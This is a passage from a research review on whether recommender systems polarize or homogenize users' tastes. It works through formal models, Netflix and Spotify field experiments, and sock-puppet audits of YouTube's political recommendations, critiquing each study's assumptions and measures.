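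The paper does not relate $\delta$ or $k$ to real people. Jiang and colleagues write that interest is hidden and that studying its drift in practice requires a good proxy for it.

### One item that drives two users apart

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent taste as a direction instead of a quantity. A user's preference is an arrow $p$ of length 1 and an item is another arrow $v$ of length 1. Their product $p \cdot v$ is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if the user loves the item, 0 if she is indifferent and −1 if she can't stand it. After the user consumes the item, her preference becomes

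$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p + \eta\,(p \cdot v)\,v}{\lVert p + \eta\,(p \cdot v)\,v \rVert}$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how strongly one item changes her, and the division brings the arrow back to length 1. She moves towards an item she likes and away from one she dislikes, because $p \cdot v$ is then negative. Psychologists call this tendency *biased assimilation*.

Suppose that the item points along the horizontal axis, so $v = (1, 0)$, and that $\eta = 0.2$. Ann's preference is at 60 degrees to the item and Ben's is at 120 degrees.

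| | Start | $p \cdot v$ | Before rescaling | New angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.5 | (0.60, 0.87) | 55.3° |
| Ben | (−0.50, 0.87) | −0.5 | (−0.60, 0.87) | 124.7° |

Seeing the same item has widened the gap between Ann's and Ben's tastes from 60 to 69 degrees. Each further showing divides the tangent of each person's angle to the item by $1+\eta$. (The formula in the paper's first proposition has an error in an exponent, but its proof gives this rate.) After ten showings, Ann is at about 16 degrees and Ben at about 164, so their tastes are nearly opposite.

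Dean and Morgenstern took their rule for how tastes change from earlier work by Jan Hązła and colleagues, who showed that it can polarize people without personalization. In the earlier model, if everybody sees the same randomly chosen content, the population almost surely ends up at two opposite poles, given unlimited time.

Personalization changes which tastes people end up with. Suppose a recommender shows Ann, whose taste is at 60 degrees, and Ben, whose taste is at 120, the closest available item, which for both is at 90 degrees. Both like it, and after one showing Ann is at 64 degrees and Ben at 116. With more showings, they end up with identical tastes. If the catalogue also had items at exactly 60 and 120 degrees, neither would move. The distribution of final tastes therefore depends on the initial tastes and on how rich the catalogue is. Dean and Morgenstern call the loss of variety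 around each item *mode collapse*, and distinguish it from polarization, which concerns the whole population.

In the model, a recommender could also earn nearly perfect ratings while knowing almost nothing about its users, because repeatedly showing a user any item she likes even slightly makes her love it. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) describes a related pattern in another simulation, where the polarizing effect of recommendations was closely tied to their success in raising the click-through rate. Dean and Morgenstern suggest keeping a user's taste roughly where it was by randomly mixing items from different sides of it, in proportions that make the pulls cancel out. This works if the catalogue is rich enough and people become less impressionable over time.

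Ann and Ben move apart only because Ben recoils from what he dislikes. If the item pulled him as strongly as it now pushes him, he would move to 115 degrees instead of 125, and he and Ann would move closer together. The result therefore depends heavily on whether people recoil from disliked content, how often, and how far. Dean and Morgenstern do not measure this, and they leave open how to estimate such dynamics from data. They also mention evidence that people quickly tire of very similar recommendations, which would work in the opposite direction from their model.

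### Two proofs of inevitability

Both of these models keep the items fixed. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) lets creators change as well as users. Users change according to a version of the rule above. Creators move towards users who like their work and away from those who dislike it, as they might if the platform paid them by average rating. The recommender is more likely to show users creators who match them, but every creator has at least a small chance of reaching every user.

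Lin and colleagues prove that, from almost any starting point, users and creators must end up in either one tight cluster or two that are exact opposites. The proof assumes that creators adapt slowly enough compared with users, and that everything a user likes or dislikes affects her by at least some minimum amount. From almost any state, some finite sequence of recommendations leads to these clusters, and nobody can leave them afterward. Every recommendation has a positive probability, so the whole sequence does too, and an event with a positive chance of happening in each round will eventually happen.

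The phrase "guaranteed to polarize" in the paper's abstract overstates this result, because the theorem also covers the case in which everybody ends up in one cluster and agrees. The theorem also gives no rate, so "eventually" could mean a very long time. In the paper's own simulated setting, with 100 users, 50 creators and fairly weak personalization, the proof guarantees a probability of only about $10^{-257}$ for a single step of the required sequence. The simulations are more informative about speed, since nearly all of them approached polarization within 1,000 steps, even though they broke one of the theorem's conditions.

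The more evenly the recommender spread its recommendations across creators, a measure meant to increase variety, the faster the population polarized, because all creators then faced much the same audience and moved in similar directions. By contrast, random recommendations gave the slowest drift in the model by Jiang and colleagues. That model has no creators and only one user, so it has no way for different people's content to become more alike.

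Showing each user only the most relevant creators reduced polarization. Lin and colleagues measure polarization by the average absolute cosine between creators, which is 1 if every pair is identical or opposite. With weak personalization, it was 1.00 when users could see all 50 creators, 0.50 with the top ten and 0.27 with only the top one. Fifty creators scattered at random would also score about 0.27, so showing only the top one preserved nearly all the variety among creators. But each user then saw practically the same thing every time, which is a filter bubble by Anwar and colleagues' definition.

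Lin and colleagues give two reasons why real platforms might not behave as their theorem predicts. Real recommenders filter out most items before ranking the rest, and some features of users, such as age, don't change with what they watch. Polarization was weaker in simulations that held some of the users' features fixed. The researchers also ran the model on MovieLens, a set of real film ratings, but they used the ratings only to set the starting positions and still assumed how users and creators would react.

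Tang, Huang and Sang (2025) also claim that an outcome is inevitable. In *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, they conclude that recommendations must become less diverse and users more alike. The users in their model have *confirmation bias*, set by a parameter that makes them more likely to approve of items that match their interests and to reject others. A user's interests move towards an item's category after approval and away from it after rejection. The model can also mix in the interests of the user's friends.

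Their proofs cover less than that, because they assume that the recommender ignores friends and that no user is generally lenient or harsh in their feedback. The proof that users become alike applies only to pairs who already share a strong enough interest in the same category. It also measures likeness by a product that grows when the two users' arrows get longer, even if the angle between them stays the same. With two equally large categories, the simplified equations behind the proof only lengthen the arrows, which would count as homogenization under the theorem. The simulations avoid this problem by rescaling the arrows. On data from Ciao, a review site, recommended categories became less varied over time at every level of personalization tested, and friends generally became more alike.

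The items, the links between friends and the users' initial interests in those simulations came from Ciao, but the model generated all later approvals and rejections. The same arrow represents both the recommender's picture of the user and the taste that produces her feedback, so when it moves, the model does not distinguish between the recommender learning something and the user changing. The researchers vary the strength of confirmation bias as a setting, so the simulations show what follows if people have more or less of it, but not how much real Ciao users have.

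### Disorder, consensus and polarization

Other models suggest that no single outcome is inevitable. In *Effect of collaborative-filtering-based recommendation algorithms on opinion polarization*, Bellina, Castellano and colleagues (2023) use methods from statistical physics to study a group of users who repeatedly follow recommendations from *user-user collaborative filtering*, a common type of algorithm that recommends what similar users chose. The outcome depends on two settings: the similarity bias, which is the weight the algorithm gives to the most similar users, and the popularity bias, which is the weight it gives to the best-rated items.

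Depending on these settings, the population ends up in one of three phases. In the disordered phase, no common pattern forms. In the consensus phase, users converge, and in the polarized phase, they split into groups that each focus on a single item. "Polarization" here isn't specifically political, so a group that plays only one song would count. Near the boundary between disorder and polarization, Bellina and colleagues found a region where recommendations are personal without creating filter bubbles.

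This makes general statements about an algorithm risky. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes a related model by De Marzo and colleagues in which user-user filtering did not polarize users and made their clicks more diverse, while matrix factorization polarized them. The two results are compatible if the same method can polarize users at one setting and not at another.

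Bellina and colleagues report that their model reproduces the behaviour of Last.fm users well, which brings it closer to real people than a model that takes only its starting point from data. But matching listening patterns can't show whether people concentrate on a few artists because recommendations changed their taste, because they always liked those artists, or because they never heard of the others.

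### Users who narrow by themselves

*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) is based on the third of these explanations. In its model, users have stable tastes but don't know in advance how much they will enjoy an item. They find out by trying it, and in doing so also learn something about similar items.

Suppose a user expects a value of 0 from each of four films arranged in a circle. She watches one and gets a value of 0.5. If neighbouring films have a correlation of 0.5, she now expects 0.25 from each neighbour and 0.125 from the film on the far side, so she picks a neighbour. If she had disliked the first film, she might have picked the far one, but a cautious enough user would still pick a neighbour, because she is less uncertain about its value. Users narrow their own viewing this way without any algorithm.

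In the main simulation, each user chooses 20 of 200 items. The value of each item has a personal part and a part that everybody shares, and the recommender knows only the shared part. It combines this with each user's own expectations to recommend an item. The recommendations lead users to try items less like those they have already tried, so each person chooses a wider range than they would without recommendations. But everybody receives the same information about the shared part, so different users end up with more items in common. Overlap between users, measured by the Jaccard index, is highest with the recommender, even higher than when users know their true value for every item from the start.

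In Aridor and colleagues' model, narrowing and homogenization have different causes. Users' choices narrow because users generalize from experience, and they become more alike because the recommender has more information about common tastes than about individual ones. The narrowing disappears if liking one item is no guide to liking similar ones. A study of food delivery orders that they cite gives at least some support for the assumption that users generalize, because customers did generalize from one option to similar ones. It is less clear how much information real recommenders have about each person's private tastes, and a recommender with more of it should homogenize users less.

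In the model, users' tastes stay fixed and only their beliefs change, yet they consume an increasingly narrow set of items. This makes it hard to infer taste change from clicks, so Aridor and colleagues want platforms to collect data on what users expect to like as well as what they choose.

### Calibrating the strength of taste change

To calibrate one of these models, researchers would have to set numbers such as $\eta$ from measurements of people instead of choosing them. Fitting the model to a click log is not enough, for the reasons just given. A convincing study would randomly assign some people to see many items of a certain kind and others to see few, then test their taste away from the recommender. For example, it could give both groups the same unfamiliar items and ask how much they enjoyed them. If the recommendations had changed only beliefs, as in the model by Aridor and colleagues,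 the two groups would choose differently but enjoy the same items equally once they had tried them.

The size of the effect matters as much as its existence. Suppose such an experiment found that ten showings raise users' average affinity for an item, $p \cdot v$, from 0.50 to 0.52. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, this corresponds to an $\eta$ of about 0.005. Ann would then need about 340 showings to move as far as she moved in ten with $\eta = 0.2$. If ten showings took a week, 340 would take about eight months. She would still end up at the item in the limit, so a theorem about the limit applies equally to both cases.

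The experiment should also include people who start out disliking the items, because polarization in these models depends on such people coming to dislike them more. It should vary the number of showings to find out whether the fiftieth has the same effect as the first or people have grown bored by then. And it should test people again some weeks after the recommendations stop, because if tastes drift back between showings, the effects may never add up to anything like the extremes in the models.

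Finally, researchers would need to follow the same individuals over time. In *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023) use a model to show that a recommender can considerably distort individual opinions while the distribution across the population looks unchanged. If a hundred people move from left to right and another hundred from right to left, two surveys of different random samples could find no change.

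## Field evidence from films, music and shopping

In February 2025, Netflix froze the recommender for one group of subscribers and went on improving it for another. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, compared what the two groups, 8,559,252 subscribers in all, watched over 60 days. The improved recommender made viewing slightly less concentrated on the biggest hits, which is not what the simulations of convergence would lead one to expect. (Guy Aridor is also an author of *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, but with different co-authors.)

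### Two months of improvements at Netflix

The treatment group in this holdback experiment received twelve major changes as Netflix released them, mostly early in the 60 days. The changes included separate ranking models for particular rows of the homepage, new inputs, new model designs and new weights on the outcomes the models predict. The interface stayed the same, and both groups had a personalized homepage throughout.

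| Outcome | Change relative to the frozen version |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Plays per visit | +0.47% |
| Share of first plays in a session that came from recommendations | +0.5% |
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |

The last two rows use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each title's share of plays. If ten titles each have a tenth of the plays, the index is 0.1. The index is also the probability that two random plays are of the same title. Among millions of subscribers, two random plays nearly always come from different accounts, so the fall of 1.2% means subscribers had slightly less viewing in common.

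Aridor, Chou and colleagues sorted titles by popularity into the top 5% ("superstars"), the next 45% (the "middle tail") and the bottom half (the "long tail"). The superstars' share of both recommendations and plays fell, most of all for the very biggest hits. Nearly all of the share they lost went to the middle tail, and the long tail's share barely changed.

The researchers present this as evidence against the idea that recommenders "polarize consumption", an old worry in economics that hits and niche products will both gain at the expense of everything in between. This has nothing to do with political division, so the Netflix result is not evidence against political polarization.

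Individual viewing also became broader, at least by a simple count, since the number of different titles grew about twice as fast as the number of plays. That doesn't show that people watched more *kinds* of things, because a subscriber who went from ten crime dramas to eleven would contribute to the increase. The increase may also partly reflect people starting more series and watching fewer episodes of each, since each episode counts as a play but not as a new title.

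They seem to have found more that they liked. They watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes on the first day (or to the end, if shorter) and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. The average play was about as good as before or very slightly worse. Subscribers in both groups tended to get less out of their later plays than their first ones, so the extra viewing may have lowered the average.

All six researchers worked at Netflix during the project. Netflix had tested each update separately and released it because it seemed to improve the service, so the gain in engagement is unsurprising. The shift towards the middle is more informative because Netflix doesn't use these concentration measures as its main targets.

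A more serious limit is that everyone in the experiment had a recommender. The results therefore show the direction in which one mature system is moving, but not whether Netflix subscribers are more alike than they would be if they browsed an unranked catalogue. For larger changes, only model estimates are available. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that replacing Netflix's recommender with a popularity ranking would reduce engagement by 12%. The same model implies that going back to matrix factorization, the main method of ten years ago, would reduce the number of days on which people play something by 4%. By that measure, two months of updates achieved about a twentieth of the improvement made over the decade.

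### Why a recommender falls back on hits

Recommenders learn from records of what people played, and there are far more records for popular titles. Many recommenders therefore have a *popularity bias*: they recommend popular titles more often than people's tastes warrant. Aridor, Chou and colleagues explain their results as a weakening of this bias. In the fullest version of their model, the recommender gives title $j$ the following score for user $i$:

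$$\text{score}_{ij} = \mu_j + w_j\,\eta_{ij}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\delta\lambda_j\sigma^2}{1+\delta\lambda_j\sigma^2}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the title's general appeal, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a noisy estimate of how much more this user would like it than its general appeal implies. The weight $w_j$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate counts in the score. It grows with the amount of data about the title ($\lambda_j$), the quality of the technology ($\delta$) and the variance of individual tastes ($\sigma^2$). If the weight is close to 0, the score is little more than the title's general appeal, so the recommender suggests the same hit to everyone.

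Suppose $\sigma^2 = 1$ and the recommender's estimates for one subscriber happen to be exactly right. If the technology then becomes four times as good, $\delta\lambda$ rises from 0.5 to 2 for the middling title and from 0.1 to 0.4 for the niche one.

| | General appeal | Her extra liking | True value to her | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
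| Middling title | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Niche title | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

Before the improvement, the recommender suggests the hit, which she would enjoy least of the three. Afterwards it suggests the middling title. The niche title would suit her best, but the recommender has too little data on it to give its estimate much weight.

The model also assumes that a recommendation makes a title more attractive. So some subscribers who would have watched nothing rather than the hit will watch a better match if Netflix recommends it. That would explain why total viewing and the share of plays from recommendations rose together.

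This account is sensible, but the experiment tests it only weakly. The simpler version of the model assumes that better technology helps middling titles most, and its main prediction follows almost directly from that assumption. In the fuller version, the group that gains most depends on how good the recommender already is. Hits benefit first, then middling titles, and niche titles only once the technology is extremely good. The experiment covers only part of that progression. Some of the twelve updates also changed the weights on different outcomes, so part of the shift could reflect a change in what Netflix wanted to predict rather than better predictions from the same data.

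If the account is right, the simulations and the Netflix results may both be sound. Chaney and colleagues tested recommenders trained on the short histories of 100 users, while Netflix has hundreds of millions of viewing records and far more capable models. Popularity bias should therefore be much stronger in the simulations.

### Personalized podcasts at Spotify

Spotify ran an experiment with a larger difference between the groups. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks from 18 April 2019, they all saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. In the control group, the row held the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. In the treatment group, a neural network chose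 the ten based on the user's music history and demographic details.

Personalization increased podcast streams per user by 28.9%. The whole increase came from people who would otherwise have streamed no podcasts, and who now streamed about 1.5 on average. People who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer.

For the variety within each person's listening, Holtz and colleagues used *Shannon entropy* over Spotify's 13 podcast categories:

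$$H_i = -\sum_c s_{ci}\ln s_{ci}$$

where $s_{ci}$ is the share of user $i$'s streams in category $c$. Somebody who sticks to one category has an entropy of 0, and an even split between two categories gives 0.69. Among users who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalization.

That comparison is not purely experimental, because personalization also changed who streamed a podcast, and the newcomers may have narrower tastes. Across all users, counting those who streamed nothing as 0, entropy rose by 21%. To account for the change in who listened, Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either version. They found that entropy fell by 0.07, about a tenth of the gap between one category and an even split between two. This estimate is less secure than a plain comparison of the two groups, because it relies on age, gender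 and length of membership to identify such people.

The category tags also complicate the measurement of entropy. About a third of podcasts have more than one tag, and Holtz and colleagues divided each stream evenly among a podcast's tags. A listener who played one episode of a show with two tags would therefore have an entropy of 0.69, compared with 0 if the show had one tag. Since most people tried very few shows, personalization could have lowered entropy just by recommending shows with fewer tags. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the fall came from this.

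The evidence on differences *between* users is stronger. With personalization, the typical distance between a listener's mix of categories and the average mix rose by 6%. Listening was also spread more evenly across the 1,000 most popular podcasts, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.692 to 0.642. Neither result is very surprising, since users in the control group who shared an age group, gender and country all saw the same ten podcasts.

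Holtz and colleagues also looked for effects in parts of the app that the experiment had not changed. Streams from search, the user's library and other places outside the home screen rose by 10.5%, and entropy there was 3.3% lower. They suggest that recommendations can affect what people look for by themselves, and perhaps their preferences. But the result could arise without a change in taste. The row disappeared as soon as a user had played or followed a podcast, so anyone who liked the first episode had to find the second by another route, and listening from the library counted as listening outside the home screen.

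Holtz and colleagues followed the same users until mid-July and found that the effects quickly shrank or disappeared, which is further evidence against a lasting change in taste. The first few weeks of this follow-up are the most useful, because Spotify gave everybody the personalized row in late May. But the experiment lasted only two weeks, and Spotify did not update the recommendations during it, so there was no feedback loop. We therefore can't infer from the fading effects what years of retraining would do.

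### Listening and viewing histories

Logs cover longer periods, but causes are harder to identify without random assignment. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) used records of more than 100 million users, who played songs about 70 billion times in 28 days of July 2019. They placed each song in a 40-dimensional space, where songs that often appear in the same playlists are close together. For each user, they calculated the average position of everything played, then the average cosine similarity between each song and that position.

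A high score on this measure means narrow listening. If somebody plays two songs equally often, the score is 1 when their vectors point in the same direction and 0.71 when they are at right angles. Entropy over individual songs is the same in both cases, because it counts two Beatles songs as no more alike than a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

Anderson and colleagues then split each paying user's listening into "organic" and "programmed". Organic listening came from searches, the user's own collection and playlists made by other users. Programmed listening came from personalized playlists, radio stations built around a song, and curated playlists. For the vast majority of users, programmed listening was narrower than organic listening.

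People may choose these sources for different purposes. Someone who starts a radio station from a quiet piano piece presumably wants more quiet piano, and would have wanted the same from her own library. Sample size could also explain part of the gap. A single song always scores 1, and small samples tend to score higher than large ones, so programmed listening will look narrower for anyone who does less of it.

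"Programmed" also covers playlists that human editors put together, not just algorithmic recommendations. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of music streaming, separates the two and finds that they can push the variety of a person's listening in opposite directions, depending on the type of user. It also finds that French radio stations were generally more repetitive than users' own listening, but often played more songs by less popular artists. A recommender can therefore look narrow or broad depending on whether it replaces radio or a user's own choices.

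Anderson and colleagues also followed listeners over time. Those whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 had moved away from programmed music and towards their own playlists. This could be because recommendations narrow people's listening, or because people who become more interested in music start building their own playlists. Variety was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between a user's scores a year apart. That stability doesn't rule out a general narrowing, because the researchers ranked users against others with similar activity, and those ranks wouldn't change if everyone's listening narrowed equally.

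Their one randomized experiment lasted a week and covered 540,000 users of the free service who opened playlists of hits from particular decades. Users got songs ranked by popularity, by closeness to their taste or by a trained model. Ranking by taste instead of popularity raised plays by 26% among listeners with narrow tastes and by 10% among those with broad ones. The experiment measured plays and skips but not whether anyone's listening became narrower.

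Listeners with narrow tastes were easier to please with recommendations, but they were worse customers in the long run. Among the most active free users, those with very broad tastes were 35 percentage points more likely to subscribe within a year than those with very narrow tastes. Listeners with broad tastes were also less likely to leave. Anderson and colleagues stress that they don't know whether variety causes loyalty or whether keen music lovers simply have both.

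In *Exploring the Filter Bubble*, Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014) used long-term records from MovieLens, a film-rating site that also recommends films. They measured how similar films were by the tags users had given them. According to *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity*, a post by GroupLens, the research group behind the site, the researchers asked whether the range of recommended films narrows as people rate more films, and whether the range of films they watch narrows too.

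The range of recommended films narrowed slightly over time. But Nguyen and colleagues found that users who watched the recommended films narrowed their viewing less than those who didn't, and gave higher ratings. The title of the GroupLens post overstates this evidence, because users chose whether to follow recommendations, and those who did may have been more open to unfamiliar films from the start. Aridor and colleagues built their 2019 model, in which recommendations widen each person's viewing, partly to explain this result.

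### Why the results point in different directions

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2019), by Lee and Hosanagar, reports a field experiment that introduced a recommender across several product categories. As Holtz and colleagues summarize it, variety for individual users stayed the same or increased, while variety across all users fell. Many earlier studies of sales reached similar conclusions. Holtz and colleagues' survey of that work includes *Will the Global Village Fracture into Tribes?*, by Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, which examines whether recommendations fragment consumers.

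| Study | What the recommender replaced | Variety within each user | Users taken together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aridor, Chou and colleagues | The same recommender, up to two months older | More titles | Less concentrated |
| Holtz and colleagues | A list of popular podcasts for each demographic group | Fewer categories, among listeners | More different from one another, and less concentrated |
| Lee and Hosanagar | No recommender | Unchanged or wider | More concentrated |
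| Anderson and colleagues | The same users' own choices (not randomized) | Narrower | Not compared |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Ignoring the recommendations (not randomized) | Narrowed less | Not compared |

Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Lee and Hosanagar's because the algorithms, settings and measures differed. The measures can't fully explain the difference in results for users as a group. Holtz and colleagues mainly used categories, but concentration still fell when they calculated it the more traditional way, across individual podcasts.

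The comparison group looks like a better explanation. Suppose four people each choose a film. Without recommendations, they pick four different films, so none of the six possible pairs has a film in common. If they all follow a bestseller list, they pick the same film, and all six pairs do. With personalized recommendations, Ann and Ben watch one film while Cal and Dee watch another, so two of the six pairs have a film in common. An experimenter would therefore find that personalized recommendations made these people more alike if the control group had no recommendations, but less alike if it had the bestseller list.

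The same applies to the variety of what each user consumes. A list of popular podcasts isn't based on what a person already likes, so it can easily mix comedy, crime and news. A recommender that replaces it will tend to narrow that mix. But for a shopper who always buys the same few things, any recommendation is a chance to buy something new. As in the podcast example, personalization reduced the variety of what each person read in an experiment on a news website by Claussen and colleagues (2019), which Holtz and colleagues also describe. The reduction occurred even in parts of the site that weren't personalized.

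People's tastes can also appear more alike simply because they consume more. If two people each pick 10 songs at random from 100, they will share one song on average. If each picks 20, they will share four, and the overlap as a proportion of all the songs they picked roughly doubles, even though nobody has steered them towards the same music. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020), a working paper on people who started using Spotify, adjusts for this effect. Adopters listened to a larger set of music, which by itself raised the expected similarity between them. After the adjustment, adopting Spotify made people's listening less similar, increasingly so over time and especially among heavy users.

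This effect of volume is absent from the simulations by Chaney and colleagues, because every user picks exactly one item at each step. It also doesn't explain the Netflix result, since the HHI depends on each title's share of plays, not the total. But in any study that simply counts the items two people have in common, a recommender that gets everyone to watch or listen more will appear to homogenize them, even if it shifts each person's choices in a different direction.

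## Audits of YouTube and TikTok: what the algorithm shows

Netflix and Spotify could experiment on their own customers, but outside researchers can't change what YouTube or TikTok recommends, so they record it instead. Most of these audits are about politics, and many test the accusation that YouTube's recommendations lead people from ordinary political videos to more and more extreme ones, a path journalists call a rabbit hole.

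### How an audit works

An auditor starts with a viewing history, records what the platform recommends to an account with that history, and scores each recommended video for political slant or extremity. Many then click one of the recommendations, record the new list, and repeat, producing a trail of perhaps 20 videos. Each step involves an assumption about real users.

Some audits invent a history for a sock puppet, some borrow one from a real user, and some use none at all. To avoid detection, the bots in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used American internet addresses and varied the length of their sessions. Watching videos doesn't always change recommendations as the auditor intends. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts passively watched many partisan election videos, but TikTok's recommendations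 didn't become meaningfully partisan. The researchers then turned to well-known channels that the accounts could actively search for. Without such a pilot, an auditor could wrongly conclude that an algorithm is neutral when the account was just badly trained.

To score the videos, some researchers label whole channels by hand, while others infer a video's slant from the people who share it. With channel labels, every video on a channel gets the same score. Sharing patterns show which side likes a video but not how extreme it is, since a video that only conservatives share could be white-nationalist propaganda or a routine Fox News clip.

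The most doubtful assumption is that an automated account clicks as a person would. Suppose one recommendation in five is partisan. An account that always clicks on the same position in the list will watch about four partisan videos in 20 steps. A keen partisan could watch 20, and somebody bored by politics could watch none. The platform would then adjust its later recommendations to each of them. So what the automated account sees is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what real people see.

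### Two readings of recommendations without a history

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) sorted 349 channels into four groups: media outlets, the "Intellectual Dark Web", the "Alt-lite" and the "Alt-right". The Intellectual Dark Web was a loose set of academics and podcasters, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss controversial subjects. The Alt-lite consisted of right-wing activists who flirt with white supremacist ideas but deny being white supremacists. The Alt-right consisted of people who openly support those ideas.

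Between May and July 2019, the researchers collected more than two million unpersonalized YouTube recommendations. Most were for individual videos, and about 10,000 were for related channels. The researchers then simulated viewers who started at a channel in one group, chosen with probability proportional to its subscriber count, and followed five recommendations at random. They ran 10,000 simulations for each starting group.

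| Start | Group reached within five steps | Via channel recommendations | Via video recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media | Intellectual Dark Web | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Media | Alt-lite | Just under 1% | 1.5% |
| Intellectual Dark Web | Alt-lite | 25% | 7% |
| Alt-lite | Alt-right | 4% | 0.05% |

The video figures are probably too high for a typical viewer, because more than three-quarters of the video recommendations led to channels outside the collection, and the simulated viewers never followed those. Even so, the simulated viewers almost never reached the Alt-right through video recommendations.

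The stronger evidence of movement towards the extremes comes from comments. Among people who had commented lightly on Alt-right videos in 2018, 23.3% had commented only on Alt-lite channels in earlier years, and 7.6% only on Intellectual Dark Web channels. This suggests that some people moved to more extreme channels, but they may have got there through friends, searches or links on other sites. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their work gives little insight into why people moved.

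Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, came to the opposite conclusion, that the algorithm "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content. They and a volunteer labelled 816 political channels. They then collected the recommendations that YouTube showed to an anonymous viewer and used view counts to estimate how often people saw each one. In the 2019 data, recommendations mostly led towards mainstream outlets. Of the recommendations from mainstream channels of the centre and left, 51% went to other channels in the same category, 18.2% to the partisan left and 11% to the partisan right, a category dominated by Fox News. Conspiracy and white-identity channels received almost no recommendations.

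McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, objects that Ledwich and Zaitsev's results describe only new viewers, since an anonymous account has no history. Ledwich and Zaitsev had cited a paper by YouTube's engineers to argue that YouTube was unlikely to treat logged-in users very differently, but McCann points out that the paper describes a system that uses each person's viewing history. This good objection applies equally to the study by Ribeiro and colleagues, who admit that personalization "could reveal a completely different picture".

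The findings of the two audits differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both, YouTube's video recommendations almost never led to the far right. Ribeiro and colleagues found paths there mostly through channel recommendations.

The results also depend on how a study defines "extreme". *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) restates both studies' results as the share of paths that led from moderate to extreme channels. The share is about 5% for Ribeiro and colleagues and 16% for Ledwich and Zaitsev, even though Ledwich and Zaitsev dismissed radicalization. But 11 of those 16 percentage points concern the left, for which Ribeiro and colleagues had no category.

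Neither audit provides much evidence about YouTube before 2019, when the company changed its recommender. According to Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, the changes supposedly cut the time people spent watching racist, sexist and otherwise prejudiced videos through recommendations by at least 50%, but little public evidence confirms this. Ribeiro and colleagues say that YouTube may have promoted the Alt-right more widely before they collected their data. Stories of YouTube radicalizing people in, say, 2016 could therefore be accurate even if the later audits are too.

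### Accounts trained on partisan videos

Later auditors gave their accounts a history. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* (2021) compared YouTube, Reddit and Gab in this way and found that only YouTube promoted extreme content. Ledwich and Zaitsev, now with Laukemper, repeated their earlier work using bots that had preferences and viewing histories. Their paper, *Radical bubbles on YouTube?* (2022), reports moderate filter bubbles for most of these bots, but only weak ones for those that watched conspiracy or QAnon channels. All the political bots except the mainstream one were recommended less mainstream media than an anonymous viewer, which largely vindicates McCann.

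The largest audit of this kind is by Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They trained 100,000 sock puppets, each of which watched 100 videos from one of five ideological categories for 30 seconds each. They scored every video by looking at the people who had shared it on Twitter, and counting how many prominent figures of the left ($L$) and right ($R$) those people followed:

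$$\text{slant} = \frac{R-L}{R+L}$$

If the people who shared a video followed 30 such figures on the right and 10 on the left, its slant is (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or +0.5. Videos at +0.6 or above count as "very right", and those below −0.6 as "very left".

After training the accounts, the researchers recorded each one's homepage. They then started each account on one of the training videos and followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 steps.

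| | Very-left accounts | Very-right accounts |
|---|---|---|
| First homepage recommendation is from the account's own category | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| Share of the first eight from its own category | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| Share of the first eight from the opposing side | 23.0% | 14.3% |
| Average slant of videos within its own category, start to end of the trail | −0.75 to −0.79 | +0.77 to +0.79 |

Homepage recommendations were strongly personalized. Accounts trained on centrist videos got a very-right video as their first recommendation 24.1% of the time, and training on very-right videos raised that share by about 41 percentage points. Accounts trained only on one side's videos still saw some from the other side. Few real partisans have such a one-sided history, so their homepages are probably more mixed.

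There is much less evidence of a rabbit hole. The shift in slant was at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to +1. However, this measure was unlikely to move much because it covers only videos in the account's category. If the share of very-right videos in a trail rose from a fifth to four-fifths, the average slant of those videos could stay the same.

Haroon and colleagues measured that share separately. For very-right accounts, it was 1.7 times its starting level after one step and 1.3 times after 20. They describe this as an increase deeper in the trail, but the share rose most at the first step and was lower by the 20th. For very-left accounts, it hardly changed.

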